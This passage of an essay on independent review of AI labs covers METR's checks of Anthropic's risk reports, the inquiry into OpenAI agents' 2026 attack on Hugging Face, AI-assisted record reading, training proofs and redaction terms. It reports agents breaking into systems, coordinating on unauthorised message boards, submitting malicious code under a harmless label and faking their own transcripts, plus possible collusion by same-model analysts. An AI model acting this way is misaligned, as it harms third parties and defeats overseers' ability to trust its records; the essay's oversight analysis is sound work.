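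This seems to have happened with the models' written reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR attributed the error to miscommunication inside the company. The case resembles OpenAI's accident with its graders, and it suggests that an assurance about the grader claim is weak evidence until somebody asks how the lab knows.

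METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review appeared, METR had interviewed only one person, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

An interview with one employee is weak evidence, because the lab can brief that person beforehand and few people know a whole training pipeline. A lab would find it much harder to coordinate a false story among ten engineers whom the reviewer picked from the staff list and questioned separately.

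### Statistics and selected records

A lab can compute a figure from its own records and show the reviewer only the result, but even an accurate figure can mislead. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic said that none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. According to METR, three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

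For the same report, Anthropic had scanned its RL environments for tasks that rewarded seeking power. METR thought the report included too little about the results, and softened its criticism after Anthropic privately shared more. METR also learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, although people at Anthropic had done a basic check of those. A badly configured environment could easily be among the ones a scan misses, so a reviewer who receives a statistic should ask what the lab left out of the count and how it defined what it counted.

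Genuine records can also mislead if the lab selects them. The best-documented case is the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nothing in the inquiry suggests bad faith. The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how training had produced the behaviour. The period left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, as well as the agents' further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

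The team could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. Reuters reported that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and that the team received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Little with confidence, because it did not know how OpenAI had chosen them |
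| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The set held only a minority of the agents' activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set covered the vast majority of the agents involved |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The team could test how complete they were because it also had a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate the attack. It drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board, and the team could then trace 99 of 100 newly sampled messages.

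The missing transcripts mattered because the team learned only on its last visit that some agents had faked parts of their own records. The faked transcripts showed commands the agents had not run. The team found fakes in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small experiments. A safety reviewer therefore has to ask whether the lab altered the logs and whether the model could have.

The researchers praised OpenAI for its openness and for giving them more data when they asked. A less cooperative lab could have stopped sharing data after the first visit, when the team had a plausible story and about 285 authentic transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR said a full inquiry into such an incident, which would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

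### An AI system that reads for the reviewer

An AI system can read records that the reviewer is not allowed to see and answer her questions about them. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI this way when information is too sensitive to share directly. The reviewer can then choose her own questions, although she still depends on the lab for the records.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers use summaries to study its users' conversations, which it had to keep private. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied roughly 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. A researcher wrote a question, such as what type of guidance the person wanted, and Claude answered it for every conversation. Software then grouped similar answers and gave the researchers a description of each group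 and its size. The Stanford team learned, for instance, that over half of the conversations involved people handing over work that affected others or was hard to undo.

The outside teams did not operate the tool themselves. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Each team proposed its questions, and Anthropic's researchers helped to put them into a form the tool could handle.
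2. The team tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where it could compare the answers with the text.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff approved the final questions, and Anthropic ran them on real conversations.
4. The software dropped any group with too few users or conversations.
5. Anthropic employees read every remaining group description before releasing it. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly to avoid spreading ways around Claude's safeguards, and told the researchers why.

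Errors were hard to catch because no one could look at the conversations behind a group. Some questions worked well on WildChat, which has more casual and creative chats, but produced misleading groups on real data. Anthropic withheld the results of one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had spoiled them. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't offer "nothing" as an answer, Claude will name a problem every time, even when nothing did.

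Reviewers can measure such errors. Before using Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, METR compared Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study, and the two correlated. A safety reviewer could do the same with records whose contents she already knows.

Anthropic also tested what the answers themselves might reveal by giving a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published groups. The team identified no users, but it recognised a popular open-source program because one description had kept some of the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic reasonably treated this as minor, since it exposed nobody. For trade secrets it would be a serious leak, because a distinctive phrase from a grader's instructions may be the secret itself. An AI reader in a lab should therefore return only counts or fixed answers such as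 yes, no and unclear. Counts can also reveal individual answers. If 70 out of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, anyone can work out that the one in the suppressed group showed high frustration.

The pilot does not show that the method would work if the lab were dishonest. The researchers were studying Claude's users and had little reason to distrust Anthropic, which supplied the conversations, ran the model and decided what to release. In a safety review, a lab with the same control could leave out unfavorable records or use a model that overlooks them.

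The Hugging Face inquiry shows that AI readers make mistakes even when the lab does not interfere. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described how an attacker had submitted malicious code under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

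About 5% of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no sign that its analysts had lied to protect them but could not rule it out. A reviewer could reduce this risk by bringing a model from another developer. If its weights are public, the lab can run it on its own machines, and the reviewer can check that its fingerprint matches that of the public copy.

### Proofs about training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab convince a reviewer that a computation gave a certain result without showing her the inputs. The lab first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights or the training data without revealing them. It then computes a proof, which the reviewer's computer checks. The lab can't fake the result without breaking the cryptography, but it can still commit to the wrong weights or data.

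*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs by what they certify. A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a particular answer. A proof of training shows that every update to the model followed from the committed data and weights. An audit proof certifies a single property of the training or the finished model, such as the model's score on an auditor's questions.

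Proofs of training are by far the hardest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that training runs for a long time, involves randomness, and has to carry its state from one step to the next. It also takes orders of magnitude more computation than answering a question. Researchers have reached only modest sizes so far. The first two rows below come from a summary of earlier work in *zkLLMPoT* by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), and the last row is their own result. The third row comes from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025).

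| What the proof covers | Scale | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of training | VGG-11, a small image-recognition network | About 15 minutes per step |
| Training with added noise to protect privacy | CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures | Around 100 hours |
| Fine-tuning of a small add-on to a language model | Passages of 2,048 tokens (fragments of text) | 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the add-on's size |
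| The score of a finished language model | 13 billion parameters, passages of 512 tokens | 131 seconds for the main operations |

At 15 minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days, even for the small image network. The add-on is more practical, since proving the same number of steps would take about 47 hours at the faster rate. A laptop can check the combined proof in about 0.13 seconds. This works because the large model underneath stays fixed, but a frontier lab's RL normally changes the whole model. Liang and colleagues call it impractical to prove every update of a large language model with current techniques.

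Their own system avoids the problem by having the lab prove the finished model's test score instead. The lab commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them. An auditor could use this to check a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests or to repeat private data. The system does not show how the lab trained the model, and the auditor must know the model's architecture, which Anthropic normally keeps even from METR's embedded team. The timings cover the main operations rather than a complete proof.

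Hardware could provide evidence that is easier to produce. Some chips can sign a statement naming the program they loaded, so a lab could show, without proving every calculation, that it ran a particular version of its training code. The reviewer would have to trust the chip's maker and know that no other chips took part in the run. The trial of secure enclaves by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did not cover training.

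### What could settle the grader claim

A risk report would only repeat the claim about what the graders read during training, and an assurance would add the name of someone vouching for it. Interviews can usefully reveal that nobody has checked the claim, but they can't show what the software did. A proof about the finished model doesn't help either, because the claim is about training.

A proof about the grader's inputs would come closer. Removing the reasoning from an attempt is simple text processing and should take much less computation to prove than neural network training. The lab could commit to its logs and prove that every recorded grader input came from running a fixed piece of code on a recorded attempt. Someone would still have to read the code to confirm that it also removes summaries of the reasoning. The lab would also have to prove that the model learned only from those graders'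 scores, which requires the proof of full training that nobody can yet produce at frontier scale.

With today's tools, the best option is an AI reader. It has an advantage over a visitor in a controlled room, because it can read the scoring instructions that the lab covers up and report only whether any reasoning got in. A check could go like this:

1. The lab commits to its grader logs before the reviewer says what she will look for.
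2. The reviewer compares the number of logged grader calls with the number of scores that the training run used. If there are more scores than calls, some graders are missing from the logs, much as the message board in the Hugging Face case exposed the missing transcripts.
3. The lab runs the reviewer's chosen model on every grader input. The model answers one question, whether the input contains the model's reasoning or a summary of it, and may answer "unclear".
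4. The reviewer tests the AI reader on planted reasoning, as a neutral team would test its search program, but a script does the planting because she cannot open the inputs.
5. The lab gives her the results for each environment separately.

Breaking the results down by environment can reveal a fault that the total would hide. Suppose the run made 10 million grader calls in 1,000 environments, and a fault in one small environment exposed the reasoning in all of its 1,000 calls. If the AI reader caught 90% of the exposed inputs but wrongly flagged one clean input in 1,000, it would flag about 900 faulty inputs and 10,000 clean ones. Fewer than one flag in ten would be real, so the total would look like noise. In the breakdown, a typical environment would have about 10 flags, while the faulty one would have 900 in 1,000 calls.

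A rule like Anthropic's, which drops small groups to protect privacy, could hide the environment the reviewer needs to see, so the lab would have to report every environment, however small, under a number instead of a name. A rival who saw the results would learn how many environments the lab has and how often it used each, but nothing about the tasks or scoring instructions.

This check would catch an accident like OpenAI's, which is probably the more likely way for the claim to be false, but it would not catch a lab that forged matching logs and scores.

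## What reviewers may publish

A reviewer who checks a lab's graders has to report the result, and the report can reveal secrets that she has otherwise kept. A careless remark by a seconded engineer may inform one competitor, but a published report reaches all of them on the same day, and a method that a lab allows to be published is no longer a trade secret. Reports can also reveal secrets indirectly. If a reviewer writes that the graders behaved correctly in all 1,000 environments, competitors learn how many environments the lab has. If she writes 3,000 a year later, they also learn how fast the lab is building them.

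Some of the facts that help people judge a model's risk are also commercially valuable, so reviewers can't leave out everything a rival could use. This overlap leads to arguments and redactions (the removal of specified passages before a wider audience reads a report), a person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters. METR's review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 risk report is an example. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, partly because it was so similar to Opus 4.5. To judge this argument, METR needed to know how much the scale and training had changed between the two models, which any rival would also like to know. Anthropic told METR privately. METR concluded, without publishing these details, that the changes were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to be reassuring, and it reworded one minor criticism to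 reveal less about them.

### Secrecy, approval or redaction

INPO avoids the problem by not publishing its evaluations. Rivals learn nothing from them, and neither do the people who live near the plants.

Labs have often allowed publication on condition that they approve the text. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results (METR, 2026). A right of approval affects a report even if the lab never refuses, because the reviewer writes with a possible refusal in mind. Outsiders also never see the reports that a lab blocks.

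A third arrangement lets the reviewer publish whatever she concludes, but the lab may remove passages that fall into categories fixed in advance, and only those. Its value depends on how narrow the categories are. If the contract lets the lab remove "confidential information", defined as anything the lab has not published, the lab can remove nearly everything the reviewer learned inside. Categories such as "model architecture" or "security flaws that the lab has not yet fixed" are much harder to apply too broadly, because both sides can usually tell whether a passage belongs in them.

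METR's terms in 2026 ranged from a full veto to narrow redactions. The terms for Opus 5.5 in the table come from the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

| METR's work | What the lab could do to the text |
|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, March | Redact it or veto it altogether |
| Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering February and March | Redact or anonymise its own non-public facts, but not approve the report |
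| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approve or refuse the whole post |
| Test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, September | Review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final version |
| Embedded work at Anthropic, from October | Require narrowly defined redactions |

OpenAI insisted on approving the June post, although it had given up that right for the four-company report. One likely reason is that METR avoided comparing the companies in that report, while the June post covered a single named product.

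### The evaluators' letter and the October negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that the evaluators should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase specifies who decides what counts as a secret.

The same month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The last two conditions affect what is published because an evaluator who fears losing access or a contract may soften a report before any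 lawyer reads it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

In October Reuters reported that the labs had been asking for much more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. One person said that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October in its talks with some evaluators.

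Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told its existing evaluators that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

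Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but the replies left much of its account undisputed. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI denied only that it wanted to approve whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind the labs already use with some evaluators. It can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such clauses are normal between technology companies and their suppliers, but in a safety review, a broad definition of "confidential" would let a lab control a report without asking to approve it.

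The White House accord did not help evaluators in these talks because it calls for independent evaluation without specifying how to conduct it. The terms therefore depend on what each evaluator can negotiate.

### The terms that followed

On 15 October Anthropic announced different publication rights for each of its three tiers of evaluators, as Reuters reported:

- Evaluators in tier 1 need Anthropic's approval to publish.
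- Evaluators in tier 2 can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
- METR, in tier 3, has similar rights. Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

These rules most restrict the evaluators who have seen the least confidential information. That makes more sense as a trial period than as protection for secrets, because a firm that has studied one narrow question has few secrets to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's publication rights after its current review. But a critical report from a new evaluator is the easiest to block. Anthropic could reduce that worry by promising to publish its reasons whenever it refuses approval.

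OpenAI's terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and one on tests, internal use and monitoring. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot.

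Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which would make readers suspicious. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. However, to get an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only a few people knew the fact, OpenAI may be able to work out who mentioned it, which gives employees a reason to keep quiet.

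Transluce, another of the assessors, is not allowed to publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This stops rivals from learning how strong an unreleased model is, but it also hides results on models that could do harm inside the company before anyone outside knows the models exist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for "responsible disclosure periods", security researchers' term for the time a company gets to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it. Such a delay is easy to justify for work like the three-week exercise METR listed in October, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

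### Checking the redactions

Readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassment, so someone independent has to read the original. METR did this for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 risk report and judged the redactions by four criteria:

1. Scope: what sort of information did Anthropic remove, and how much of it?
2. Justification: does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
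3. Balance: do the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in knowing?
4. Materiality: do any of the removed passages bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Anthropic removed five passages. It labelled four as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the explanation should also mention operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

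The verdict is believable, partly because METR included small criticisms that it could easily have left out. But Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, so METR was not entirely free to criticize. METR wants future agreements to let the lab redact parts of a review but not veto it.

The check also covered only what Anthropic had written and then removed. METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have published the other facts it supplied in private messages. Some of those facts changed the review. For example, METR had criticised Anthropic for not explaining why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. It dropped the criticism after Anthropic explained the cause privately, and marked the issue as resolved by private correspondence. Readers therefore know that METR accepted an explanation, but they cannot judge it themselves.

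A lab can also keep information from a reviewer. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the need to protect its intellectual property. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused a request, but it cannot apply METR's criteria to material it has not seen.

In a sentence near the top of the four-company report, METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important, and it admitted that this was subjective and that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. The companies had removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where. Readers have METR's assurance that the missing details would not have changed the conclusions, but they cannot test that judgement. METR also sent the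 companies a draft a week before publication, for information and not for approval, and made minor edits after their comments.

The report on the Hugging Face attack went through heavier editing. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that concern about deterring other companies from inviting investigators after a serious incident had influenced their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. Changes of emphasis are harder to check than redactions, because a black bar shows where something is missing. Reviewers could keep the draft they sent to the lab and let another evaluator compare it with the published version.

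The five passages redacted from the Opus 4.6 report mattered little because METR's main doubts were about how the model behaved in tests, which Anthropic had mostly described in public. Redactions did more damage to METR's November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, removing most of its best evidence. A lab's pace of research is both a warning sign and a commercial secret, so even an honest lab with narrow redaction categories would have to remove much of the evidence.

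### Whether to publish at all

INPO's argument that secrecy makes people more candid is plausible. However, the evidence is mainly INPO's own testimony, and no comparable group of US plants had public evaluations. Keeping a report secret prevents leaks through it, but it is unclear how many leaks this would prevent at AI labs. Evaluators' published reports have not led to any well-known loss of a lab's methods, though labs had often removed material from those reports or approved them before publication.

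Some evidence supports publishing reviews. Peer reviews of American audit firms affected which firms clients chose, which could only happen because clients could find out the results. Reviewers also seem able to publish blunt criticism without losing access, since Huawei kept supplying code despite years of public criticism from the board that oversaw its Banbury centre. But published reviews can still be lenient, as reviews of the largest accounting firms may have been.

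Public criticism may also lead labs to improve their work. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 review on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic revised its risk report by 3 March. METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones, and listed them in an appendix so that readers could see what had changed. Anthropic might have made the same changes if METR had raised the criticisms privately. The approval process was quick. METR submitted the final review on 4 March, and it appeared on 12 March.

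INPO's secrecy also depends on the fact that an insurer and the NRC's resident inspectors see its evaluations. AI labs have no equivalent readers, so if they kept their reviews equally secret, usually nobody outside the lab and the review body would know about a bad result. Publication partly makes up for the missing regulator, although secrecy would be easier to defend if a regulator had the right to read full reports.

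US law on auditors offers a compromise. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. If the firm doesn't, the board publishes the criticisms. An AI review body could treat weaknesses in a lab's internal procedures the same way, which would give the lab a strong reason to fix them. It would need a much shorter deadline for a model already in use.

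### Publishing a result on the grader claim

Suppose a reviewer finds that graders read the model's reasoning in one environment, which produced 1,000 of a run's 10 million grader calls. She can report that the claim was false for 0.01% of calls and that the fault affected every call in that environment. Readers can't work out from either figure how many environments Lab A has. The scoring instructions can also stay secret, because the fault was that the graders received the reasoning, regardless of how they scored it.

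The type of task is harder to leave out because it affects how serious the accident is. The accident probably matters little if the environment taught the model to format spreadsheets, but if it taught the model to break into computers, the model may have learned to hide its plans where people most need to read them. Lab A might object that naming the task would reveal to rivals what it is training, in which case the reviewer could write "a cybersecurity task" and leave out the details. If Lab A insists on removing even those words, she could add that the missing fact makes her more worried, provided that their agreement lets her explain how redactions affect her conclusions.

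The reviewer's evidence also affects what she can publish. If Lab A refused to confirm the fault, then under terms like Apollo's she could not report it on an engineer's word alone, but she could if she found the reasoning in the grader logs.

If the review team includes engineers from rival labs, the review body's permanent staff should write the report and handle any dispute over redactions. A seconded reviewer who publicly argued that Lab A was hiding too much might be right, but her employer would benefit from the accusation and from anything Lab A released in reply.
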